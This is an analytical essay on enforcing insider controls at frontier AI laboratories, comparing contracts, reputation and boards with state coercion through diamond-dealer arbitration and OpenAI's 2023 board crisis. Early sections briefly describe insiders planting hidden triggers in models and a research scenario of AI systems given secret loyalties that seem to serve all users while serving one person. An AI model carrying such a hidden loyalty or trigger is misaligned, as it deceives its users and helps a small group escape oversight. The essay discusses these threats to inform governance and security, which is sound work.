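# Can private ordering replace state coercion in enforcing insider controls at frontier AI laboratories?

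## Insider controls and the two ways of enforcing them

A frontier AI laboratory is a firm that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three are commercial firms rather than arms of a state, and their staff sign contracts, hold shares and change employers much as other software workers do.

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a laboratory's models, code, computers or decisions, from a contractor to the chief executive. Insider controls are the rules and technical limits that stop insiders from stealing, sabotaging or misusing what they can reach. Laboratories write most of these controls themselves, but it is harder to get people to follow them when they would gain by breaking them. Some people favour enforcement by private ordering, which includes contracts, pay, reputation, audits and insurance,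 while others favour state coercion through police and prisons.

### What an insider can reach

An AI laboratory's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights to itself) costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief who ran one would escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push its developer towards caution. As of December 2025, no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed, but a laboratory might not know that its weights had been stolen, because copying leaves the original in place.

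An insider can also damage a model without taking anything. Insiders already hold working credentials, which makes it easier for them than for outside attackers to corrupt training data or plant a trigger, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). A trigger is a hidden pattern that makes the model misbehave when it appears in the input. The evidence of actual sabotage is thin, but it includes a Chinese news report, cited by Reuters, that an intern interfered with model training by altering code.

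Insiders can misuse a model without stealing or damaging anything. Laboratories run advanced models internally, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) includes among the dangers that people inside the company could use these models for large-scale cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Controls on what leaves the premises do not prevent such misuse, because nothing has to leave.

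### What the controls look like

Anthropic gave a fairly specific account of its own controls, which numbered more than 100, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard in May 2025. One is two-party authorisation, which prevents anyone from opening the model's weights alone, so a thief must recruit or fool a colleague. Another is change management, which requires system changes to follow a set procedure and so makes quiet sabotage harder. A third is allowlisting, which lets staff computers run only programs the firm has approved.

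The control most specific to AI is a cap on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are large, so a cap makes copying them slow. As an illustration, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 28 hours under a cap of ten megabytes a second, and more than eleven days under a cap of one megabyte a second. A transfer that large and long looks unusual, and security systems can block it. Anthropic called its version preliminary and said it expected to lower the limits over time.

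Two further controls, logging and vetting, are more familiar from banks and government departments. Logging records who opened what and when. Vetting checks a person's background before granting access, but a private employer can find out only so much. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities among the tasks that need public-private coordination, alongside government sharing of classified threat intelligence. Gekker and colleagues argue that hostile states pose dangers beyond what any one company can handle. Some of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, but the point about intelligence hardly depends on that, because a company cannot screen for foreign agents whom only a spy service knows about.

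Anthropic designed its 2025 controls mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, and said it was still improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The policy then in force excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders from the scope of that standard. The Anthropic Frontier Safety Roadmap now lists dangerous use of the company's models "within Anthropic itself" as something to prevent. Someone also has to administer these controls by setting the data cap, granting exceptions and reading the logs, and someone else can tell that person to stop.

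### The thief, the believer and the boss

The thief wants to use stolen material to make money or advance a career. In January 2026, a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Thieves respond to incentives, at least roughly, and most contract and criminal law assumes that people do.

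Higher pay will not deter an employee who acts from conviction. She may corrupt a training run because she thinks the laboratory is building something monstrous, or publish the weights because she thinks the technology belongs to everyone. She may also be right about the danger, which complicates enforcement because an employee who takes documents out of the building may be committing a breach or reporting one. An enforcement scheme needs a protected route for warnings, or its controls will also silence the people best placed to notice misconduct by the laboratory's leaders.

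The leader can order the controls lifted, without having to break in or steal anything. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an extreme version of this problem in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. In the past, people who seized power needed the cooperation of many others, especially soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to do the same work would remove that need. The paper describes three ways this could favour a small group. Leaders could build a workforce of AI systems loyal to themselves. They could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that a model seems to serve all its users while it works for one person, and later models trained with its help could inherit the loyalty. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI capabilities in strategy, weapons design and hacking to themselves. The argument is about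 what could happen with systems more capable than those of 2025, not what has happened. But the weak point it identifies already exists in ordinary companies, where security staff report to executives.

### Private ordering and state coercion

Private ordering means rules that private parties make and enforce through contract, exclusion, reputation, pay, audit or insurance. Examples include a laboratory dismissing an engineer, a customer cancelling an order after a bad audit, and an insurer refusing cover. State coercion means enforcement by public authority, including search, arrest, prison and the compulsory shutdown of a business.

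Lawsuits over broken contracts combine private ordering with state coercion. A public court issues the judgment, but the parties wrote the rule, the injured firm decides whether to sue, and the usual remedy is money. For most purposes these lawsuits belong with private ordering, although they rely on the state to enforce the judgment.

### When a threat deters

Economists since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) have treated deterrence as a comparison of expected gains and losses. Let G be what the insider gains from a breach, p the chance of being caught, and S the sanction, meaning everything the insider loses if caught. The threat deters when

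G < p × S.

All three quantities are as the insider perceives them. An alarm that nobody knows about deters no one, however well it works, although it may still catch someone.

Suppose a laboratory's contracts impose damages of $50 million for copying weights, the laboratory catches half of those who try, and a rival offers $10 million for a copy. The expected loss of $25 million exceeds the offer, so in theory the rule deters copying. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented, and each of the last three rows changes one of them.

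| Insider | G | p | S | p × S | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insider whom the contract assumes | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | Yes |
| A thief who owns only $4 million | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | No |
| An employee acting from conviction | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | No |
| A leader who can switch off the logs | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | No |

The thief fails the test because S is too low, since a court cannot collect money that he does not have. Even if the laboratory caught every thief, he would stand to lose only $4 million against a gain of $10 million. Prison might deter him. If he would give up $30 million to avoid a sentence, S rises to $34 million and the expected loss to $17 million, so the theft no longer pays. Actual penalties suggest that most of the deterrence has to come from prison. An OpenAI engineer whom US prosecutors charged in October 2026 with trying to record confidential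 meetings faces at most five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*; the allegations remain unproved. The fine is very small compared with an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

An employee acting from conviction is hard to deter because G, her gain from the breach, is so large. The figure of 100 represents what she would sacrifice to carry it out, and at the same rate of detection a sanction would have to exceed $200 million to outweigh it. Prison probably would not weigh that much with someone who expected to go there and acted anyway. The remaining options are to make the breach impossible by limiting her access beforehand, or to restrain her physically afterwards, which lawyers call incapacitation. Her employer can limit her access, but only the state can lawfully restrain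 her for any length of time.

Heavier penalties work poorly against the leader because he can keep lowering p, his chance of being caught. To deter him, the penalty S must exceed $100 million if that chance is one in ten, and $1 billion if it is one in a hundred. He therefore has to be monitored by someone he cannot dismiss. In the scenario that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, a successful breach also leaves nobody able to punish it.

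### The case for each

Supporters of private ordering argue that private bodies know the technology and can act quickly. A laboratory can cancel a login within minutes and dismiss an employee the same day, on evidence that would not persuade a jury. It can also forbid conduct that no statute mentions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a related case for private auditors with deep access to laboratories' confidential information, so that the world does not depend wholly on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. They do not favour pure self-regulation, because firms that assess themselves have a patchy record in other industries.

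The opposing view is that only a state can impose sanctions large and certain enough to enforce insider controls. Customers can take their business elsewhere, but most of the people whom a stolen or misused model could harm have no business with the laboratory to withdraw. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then rated four possible arrangements for AI. It rated government-enforced standards high for both security and likely compliance, industry-led certification medium-low on both, and self-regulation with voluntary government help low. Of these three, it rated government enforcement the most burdensome for firms and self-regulation the least.

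These ratings are analysts' judgements about regimes that do not yet exist. They concern whether firms adopt security standards, which only partly determines whether an individual obeys them. Mitch and colleagues also acknowledge an advantage of the private approach. People in the industry may follow rules more faithfully if they helped write them, and such rules are more likely to fit how laboratories operate.

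Much of the dispute is over whether private sanctions are too small or of the wrong kind. If they are too small, a contract can enlarge them, for instance by withholding more of an employee's pay until after years of good conduct. But if enforcement requires the power to search a home or jail someone, a contract can't provide it. State enforcement has a weakness too, because a government that takes over enforcement can also order the controls lifted. This matters most when the threat is the country's leader, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count heads of state among those who might use AI to seize power. Proposals for licensed private auditors aim to divide enforcement between the state and private parties.

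### Four questions for any enforcer

The same four questions apply to a trade association, an insurer or a criminal court: who detects a breach, who decides that it was one, what the sanction can take away, and whether the sanctioner will carry it out. Detection affects p. The decision does too, because an insider judged by friends has less to fear from discovery. What the sanction can take away determines S.

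The fourth question matters because the formula assumes that anyone who is caught is punished. If the laboratory with the $50 million damages clause enforces it in only one out of three of the cases it detects, the expected loss falls from $25 million to a little over $8 million. The rival's offer of $10 million then becomes worth taking, although neither the contract nor the alarms have changed.

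A laboratory may hold back from enforcing its insider controls because of race pressure, the prospect of falling behind rivals if enforcing a rule slows its work or loses it key staff. The engineer who broke the rules may be the one who knows how to finish the next model, and a competitor may hire her within the week. Race pressure has already led a laboratory to change a published commitment. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards; it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That pledge concerned the pace of development rather than the conduct of insiders, but a firm that will not pause when its safeguards are inadequate may also be unwilling to punish a valuable colleague. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP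 v3.0* concludes that honesty about such constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments that a firm will not follow in practice. That seems right, and it is also a reason to be cautious about relying on any private promise of punishment.

Governments face similar pressure. Scott Kupor, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, argued in October 2026 that slowing AI development would not stop rival nations from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. A government that accepts this argument has a reason not to shut a laboratory down, even though it has the power to do so.

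## Diamond dealers: when trade is policed without courts

Diamond dealers in New York hand one another valuable stones on credit, often on a spoken promise alone, and they rarely sue when something goes wrong. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Lisa Bernstein, 1992) explains how they manage this, though legal scholars still dispute the explanation. The case bears on AI laboratories because diamonds and model weights are both worth a great deal, and a thief can carry either out of the building and find a buyer abroad.

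### How dealers trade on trust

The trade centres on the Diamond Dealers Club, a bourse (a members' trading hall) that had about 2,000 members when Bernstein wrote. Members handled roughly 80% of the uncut diamonds entering the United States. An applicant needs two years in the industry. The club posts his picture for ten days so that members can object, then keeps him on probation for two years. He also agrees to take any dispute with another member over diamonds to the club's arbitrators, and a member who goes to court instead faces a fine or expulsion.

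Two dealers can close a bargain with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, a blessing that the club's rules treat as binding. Often the buyer instead writes the terms of his offer on an envelope with the stone sealed inside and signs across the seal. The offer binds him until one o'clock the next day. Buyers commonly pay after 30 or 60 days, about as long as it takes to cut a stone. Many dealers cannot easily borrow from a bank, so the seller in effect lends them the price.

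The envelope mainly protects sellers from their own brokers. Without it, a broker who heard an offer of $500 a carat could tell the seller it was $400 and keep the difference. Bernstein points out that reputation does little to deter this, because nobody is likely to find out. So even dealers who trust one another's word rely on a physical safeguard where a breach would be hard to detect, much as a laboratory requires two people to open a model's weights.

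### Arbitration and the picture on the wall

Late payment is easy to detect because the seller knows when payment was due. Members brought roughly 150 disputes a year to the club, and most settled at a compulsory conciliation meeting. The rest went to panels of dealers elected by the members. These arbitrators follow trade custom, announce a decision within ten days of the hearing and give no reasons. They can also award more than the victim lost. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he himself had put it. The panel made the accuser apologise in public and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

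If the loser pays promptly, the club keeps the case secret. If he has not complied within ten working days, it posts the decision in the clubroom with his picture and informs all twenty bourses then in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses. Dealers who see the picture can punish him by refusing him credit, which requires no sacrifice because they would not want to extend credit to someone who has just shown that he does not pay.

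The club uses suspension more often than expulsion, because an expelled member has nothing more to lose by suing, while a suspended one still hopes to return. A court may cancel a bankrupt dealer's debts, but the club will still suspend him unless he arranges to repay his creditors in the trade in full, over whatever period he can manage.

Bernstein thinks the arbitrators matter less than a dealer's reputation among other dealers. Each dealer in effect posts a reputation bond, worth the future profit he would lose if people stopped trading with him, minus whatever he could make up elsewhere. Her evidence is that dealers said they offered outsiders the same terms as members, even though the club need not hear disputes with outsiders. This evidence is self-reported, but it fits her finding that dealers outside the club also seldom sued one another.

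### Whether the courts matter

According to Bernstein, dealers dislike courts because courts handle their disputes badly. A case in New York could take up to three years, and a dealer short of capital would lose other deals while he waited. Judges hesitate to award lost profits, which are guesswork when a stone's value depends on who cuts it and whom he knows. A public lawsuit also exposes a dealer's sources and customers. Arbitrators who know the trade can settle disputes quickly and privately.

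Barak Richman, another legal scholar, focuses instead on enforcement. *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (Richman 2006) argues that courts fail the trade because they cannot stop a thief from hiding the stones, leaving the country and selling them. A later essay, *Norms and Law* (Richman 2012), separates the cost of judging a dispute from the cost of making the loser comply, and says that scholars have given private tribunals too much credit for judging well. The distinction matters for AI laboratories because a panel of engineers might understand a case of suspicious file access far better than a jury would, but still be unable to make an engineer who has already left the country comply with its ruling.

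State courts support the club's private enforcement, so the diamond trade is not policed entirely without them. A New York court will confirm an arbitration award, which then has the same force as the court's own judgment, and the club's rules make the loser pay an extra 15% towards the winner's legal costs. Courts also decline to hear cases that members have agreed to arbitrate.

Bernstein answers that winners rarely ask a court to confirm their awards. This is weak evidence, because losers who expect a court to enforce an award will usually comply before anyone asks it to. Richman's point about flight is a better answer, since a court order is no more useful than the club's own ruling once a dealer has vanished with the stones. The courts can partly explain why dealers who stay in New York with assets to lose obey the rulings, but not why so few dealers flee.

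The state has also limited what the club can do. In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, ostensibly for insulting the trade in the press. According to Bernstein, the real reason was his published price list, which other dealers disliked. He challenged the expulsion in court, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation that it later dropped, and the club eventually took him back. By the time Bernstein wrote, the club would not expel a member over an unpaid award until a court had affirmed the decision.

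Rapaport had not cheated anyone, and Bernstein concludes that this is why the club could not shut him out of the industry. Exclusion works when other traders learn something they want to know from it. That is somewhat reassuring, but the club did try to exclude him, and an association of AI laboratories with the power to exclude thieves could also try to exclude an employee who had embarrassed the industry by telling the truth about it.

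### Families, congregations and cotton merchants

Ordinary self-interest does not obviously explain why dealers stay honest. A broker may earn a commission of only 1 or 2% on stones worth many times his annual income. Many brokers are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages a court might order. One dealer admitted to Richman that there is no real way to collect from someone who does not want to pay. The club can threaten only those who want to keep trading.

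Richman finds two further sources of discipline. Most established dealers belong to family firms, and a young dealer inherits the standing of the relative who brought him in. These family ties solve a problem that every reputation system has with people near the end of their careers. A dealer of seventy has few deals left to lose, but a theft would also ruin his children and nephews, so he may have more reason to be honest than he had at forty.

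Most brokers and cutters, by contrast, are ultra-Orthodox Jews, many of them poor, who hope to leave the trade for religious study rather than pass on a business. They often hold other people's diamonds with no written record. If they stole, they would lose their standing in the community, including honours at prayer, places at sought-after schools and good marriages for their children. The club's arbitrators can also bring a case before a rabbinical court, whose heaviest penalty is excommunication.

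Richman describes this with a model borrowed from economics. A member's well-being depends on ordinary goods and on goods that only the community can provide, and it falls to zero if he lacks either. A simple version multiplies the two, so 10 units of ordinary goods and 5 of community goods give a well-being of 50. If he steals enough to have 1,000 units of ordinary goods but must leave the community, his well-being is zero. On that assumption, no theft is large enough to tempt him. Real people are less absolute, and Richman accepts that members do occasionally steal and flee.

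Private enforcement can work without a shared religion. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) describes American cotton merchants and textile mills that have kept most of their disputes out of court since the mid-1800s. Disputes between a merchant and a mill go to a board with one arbitrator from each side's trade association. The arbitrators read the papers with the parties' names blacked out, and they agreed in all 28 cases between 1975 and 1996. The associations send the written opinions to their members. The Memphis Cotton Exchange, whose roughly 90 member firms typically handled about three-quarters of the American trade, can expel a firm that refuses arbitration or defies an award. Bernstein reports that traders comply promptly.

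The cotton trade works to build social ties, for instance with a summer course for newcomers, but it does not rely on religious leaders. It also avoids the diamond trade's worst problem, dealers fleeing the country with the goods, because a bale of cotton weighs about 500 pounds and is hard to flee with. The cotton system shows that firms will obey private judges in disputes over quality and delivery, but it is much weaker evidence about theft.

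### What happened when the trade spread

Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation* describes how growth strained the diamond system. From the 1980s, merchants among the Jains of Palanpur, a small religious minority in India, built a cutting industry that came to polish nine out of ten of the world's diamonds. They had tight family networks of their own. Unarmed couriers from a single Gujarati community carried their stones between Mumbai and the cutting factories. In Richman's earlier account, these couriers moved about $4 million of diamonds a day in groups of thirty, for salaries of less than $50 a month.

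Private enforcement is harder when members of different networks deal with each other. A New York broker's congregation has no authority over a Jain dealer in Mumbai, so each community has to punish its own members for cheating outsiders. It has some reason to, because its other members want the outsiders' business. But this gets harder as each community grows and its members know less about one another. Bernstein had already found the world federation looking for substitutes for gossip. One proposal would have required every bourse to keep a fax machine for sending credit information.

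A more serious weakness was that the system did not protect outsiders. Rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and elsewhere paid for their wars with diamonds, and for decades dealers bought the stones and mixed them with others. The victims did not belong to any bourse and could not punish dealers by withdrawing business. The industry acted only when campaigners threatened the demand for engagement rings. This led in 2002 to the Kimberley Process, under which governments certify the origin of each shipment of rough diamonds and customs officers check the certificate. When Richman wrote, people still disputed how well it worked. The industry could punish a late payer on several continents, but it had not punished members who helped to finance civil wars, and the remedy depended on governments.

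### What a place in the trade is worth

The logic of a reputation bond fits in one line of arithmetic. Suppose that an honest member gains v a year from belonging to the group, over and above what he could earn outside it. Money that arrives later is worth less to him than money today, and the discount rate r measures how much less. Next year's gain is worth v/(1 + r) today, the following year's is worth v/(1 + r)², and so on. If membership never ends, these sums add up to v/r. Someone who cheats collects a gain G once and gives up everything that would have followed, so cheating pays only when

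G > v/r.

If v is $400,000 and r is 10%, membership is worth $4 million. A dealer holding $3 million of other people's stones is better off paying for them, but one holding $5 million is better off running away with them. In the deterrence formula, v/r replaces the sanction S, and the chance of discovery still matters. If the group learns of only half of all breaches, the value above which a dealer gains by running falls to $2 million.

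The threshold also falls when members expect to leave soon. The table keeps the annual gain and discount rate fixed and changes only how many years a member expects to stay.

| Years the member expects to remain | What membership is worth today |
|---|---|
| No end in sight | $4.0 million |
| 20 | $3.4 million |
| 5 | $1.5 million |
| 1 | $0.4 million |

An old dealer stays near the top row because his family can inherit his good name. A laboratory researcher cannot pass hers on in the same way, and if she expects AI to take over her job within five years, she is closer to the bottom row.

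The sums are much larger for a stolen frontier model. A thief would be unlikely to sell a copy of a model that cost $300 million to develop for that much, but even a tenth of that, $30 million, would be seven and a half times what his place in the industry is worth. For him to refuse $30 million, that place would have to bring him $3 million a year more than he could earn elsewhere. For him to refuse the full $300 million, it would have to bring him $30 million a year more.

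### Applying the conditions to AI laboratories

These studies suggest six conditions under which a group can police itself:

- Members expect to deal with one another repeatedly.
- The group is closed, so that someone it rejects cannot find equally good business next door.
- News of a breach travels cheaply and accurately.
- The harm falls on members.
- Nobody can leave with the prize.
- The gain from any one breach is small compared with the future that the cheat gives up.

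Frontier AI most resembles the diamond trade in its repeated dealing. A handful of firms train the most capable models, and many of their senior researchers have studied, published or worked together. Some return to firms they have left. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rehiring Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left to co-found a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Researchers who may later ask former colleagues for a job have good reason to treat them well.

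High pay complicates this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told Meta employees that only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size. A researcher still waiting for such money has a great deal to lose, but once she has it, next year's salary matters much less. Many people with access to sensitive systems, such as contractors and junior administrators, earn far less. Like the diamond brokers, they have modest incomes and handle very valuable things, but they don't have the brokers' congregation.

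The laboratories are not a closed group, and Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, helps to show why that matters. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), Greif describes a coalition whose members would not employ an overseas agent who had cheated any one of them. Each member had a selfish reason to take part, because an agent whom most merchants already shunned had less to lose by cheating again and was therefore a bad risk.

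Like a diamond dealer avoiding a known cheat, a laboratory has reason to avoid an engineer who stole from a competitor. But it also has a reason to hire him, because he knows how the competitor's models work. If every American laboratory turned him away, he could still join a start-up, found one or go abroad. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the laboratories formally agreed to blacklist people, they would risk breaking antitrust law.

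Gossip about who is brilliant or impossible to work with spreads quickly in a small research community, and some of it is probably right, but news of a security breach may not spread at all. A diamond dealer knows when he has not been paid, whereas a laboratory may never notice that someone has copied its weights. If it does find out, it may prefer a quiet resignation to an embarrassing announcement. Laboratories also have no equivalent of the clubroom wall where the diamond trade posts defaulters' pictures, and creating one would require someone to decide whose picture belongs there. Diamond arbitrators usually had to decide only whether a person had paid. It is harder to establish whether an engineer took documents to sell them or to warn the public, and a posted picture would not show which of these had happened.

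*Order Without Law* (1991), Robert Ellickson's study of cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, is most useful for understanding harm to members. Ellickson found that neighbours ignored much of the county's property law and kept order by their own rules, without a club or tribunal. As Richman summarises it, ranchers heard through gossip who had misbehaved, and each responded with scorn or a refusal to help. The people harmed by a bad neighbour could punish him themselves. Ellickson hypothesises that close-knit groups tend to develop rules that make their own members better off. The hypothesis does not cover outsiders, and Richman cites a newspaper report that Israeli drug dealers used Jewish diamond networks to smuggle Ecstasy into New York.

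Theft of weights hurts the laboratory that trained them, so the laboratory has good reason to act. But if a chief executive secretly uses a model to gain political power, he mainly harms people outside the firm. His colleagues may lose nothing, and those with shares may profit. Neither the ranchers' nor the dealers' experience suggests that a group will reliably punish a member for conduct that harms strangers and enriches the group. Dealers also lacked a chief executive's power over the people who might catch them, because the club's members elected the arbitrators.

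The laboratories' biggest disadvantage compared with the diamond trade is that insiders can leave with what they steal. Diamonds are also easy to carry, but the trade relies on people who cannot bear to leave. In the years around independence, Israel's diamond industry was an exception, taking in workers with no family or religious connection to the business. Richman suggests that this worked because many were refugees from the Second World War with hardly anywhere to flee to, in a country where it was hard to hide. AI researchers are in nearly the opposite position, since several countries want their skills. The former Google engineer who stole AI secrets did so to benefit China, where disapproval in San Francisco would count for little.

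Direct supervision can partly replace community ties. Richman notes that India's large cutting factories can hire people from outside the traditional families because they supervise their workers directly. A laboratory resembles these factories more than it resembles the bourse. Its insider controls provide much of the policing that a congregation provides for the brokers, but only inside the laboratory.

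Diamond dealers do not rely on reputation for every sale. Bernstein reports that they usually sell the very largest stones at public auction, which gives them a reliable price and reduces the risk that a buyer will find one broken promise worth more than his good name. A laboratory cannot use auctions this way because its engineers need to work on the weights repeatedly, but it can reduce the same risk by ensuring that no engineer ever holds them alone.

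## OpenAI's dismissal and return of Sam Altman: boards and reputation against a firm's leader

A laboratory can stop any engineer from holding the model weights alone, but its chief executive can order that restriction lifted. Normally, only the directors have the authority inside the company to dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

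### Five days in November

On paper, the board was unusually strong. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it restructured in 2019 to raise capital, the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the whole enterprise. The independent directors held no shares, so they would lose no money by dismissing a successful chief executive. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all humanity.

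On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work. The announcement gave no example. The directors behind the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) carried reports of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, a research director.

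Talks about bringing Altman back lasted through the weekend but failed. On Sunday night Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then hired Altman and Brockman.

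On Monday staff circulated a letter threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. About 500 people had signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

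Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Nobody can tell from the signatures how many people signed to protect the sale and how many signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a new board that also included Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. D'Angelo was the only director to stay on.

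### Why the dismissal failed

A diamond dealer who refuses credit to a known defaulter loses nothing he wanted. The cost of the sanction OpenAI's directors imposed, however, fell mostly on the employees and investors whose shares depended on the company staying intact, and they refused to bear it.

The board still legally controlled OpenAI's models and computers. But much of the company's value lay in the people who could build the next model, and the board could not force them to stay. Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there could have resumed much of their work.

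An engineer who resigns alone may lose her unsold shares, and the company carries on without her. If nearly everyone resigns, the shares of the few who stay lose most of their value. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $5 million if all her colleagues stay and lose value in proportion to the number who leave, and Microsoft offers her a package worth $3 million. She should stay only if she expects more than 60% of her colleagues to stay.

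Those dollar figures are invented, but with the real signature counts, the calculation could change quickly. Once 500 of 770 people had threatened to leave, she could expect about 35% to remain, which would make her shares worth $1.75 million. At 747 signatures, they would be worth about $150,000. Each new signature gave the next employee more reason to sign. An employee who signed also gave up much less than one who left, because if the threat worked, nobody would have to leave and the shares would recover.

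The directors had little leverage against this. Owning no shares made it easier for them to act but left them with nothing to offer the staff. Sutskever described the pressure in 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor. According to Fortune (2026), he confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later backed Altman's return to try to keep the dismissal from destroying the company. In giving this reason, he did not suggest that the accusation had been wrong.

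The same calculation applies, on a smaller scale, to any employee whom a firm can hardly replace. Call B the benefit of punishing someone, mostly the future breaches it would deter, and L what the firm loses if that person leaves. A firm that looks only to its own interest punishes when

B > L.

If making an example of a rule-breaker is worth $20 million to a laboratory, it will dismiss an engineer whose departure costs it $2 million. It will probably excuse a researcher whose departure would delay the next model at a cost of $100 million. If almost the whole staff would follow a chief executive out, the cost of dismissal, L, approaches the value of the company.

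The argument has limits, because boards do dismiss chief executives, sometimes very successful ones. OpenAI's case was unusual because another company with ample money and computers was ready within three days to hire all of OpenAI's staff. Without that offer, the threat to leave would have been less credible. But frontier laboratories compete for a small pool of researchers, so if one laboratory's staff revolt, its rivals have a strong reason to make a similar offer.

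### The case against the board

Many people instead saw the revolt as a healthy check on a few people who answered to nobody, much as a court checked the diamond club when the club expelled a man for publishing prices. Four directors had removed the head of a fast-growing company without telling its employees anything specific that he had done wrong. Staff also alleged in their letter that the board had said allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. If the directors said that, employees had good reason to resist.

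An outside review later supported part of this criticism. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and did not find that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had caused it. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also criticised the board for acting without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The findings call for some caution because OpenAI did not publish the full report and the lawyers were working for the board that had replaced the one under review.

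The testimony of 2026 makes it doubtful that a better explanation would have saved the board. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, according to RTÉ. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her. Both knew far more about the complaints than most employees did and signed the letter anyway, though a public account with documents might have persuaded some of the others.

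Toner's testimony made the directors look less impulsive than they had in 2023. She said that no single incident led to the decision, and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman disputed this, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The witnesses were testifying in a competitor's lawsuit about events more than two years old, and their accounts still conflict. None of this testimony shows that Altman stole, sabotaged or secretly used a model, but the episode is evidence about whether a board can discipline a leader at all.

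Even if the staff were right about Altman, their victory is a problem for private ordering. He returned to his job more than three months before the lawyers finished examining the accusations. The employees prevailed because they could leave, and they would have had the same power if the board had caught him doing something much worse. Some would surely have refused to follow a leader who had plainly committed a crime, but a leader's misconduct is seldom plain in the first three days, and employees may lose a fortune if they accept the accusations.

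In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26% and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments before they let the restructuring proceed. One commitment requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions.

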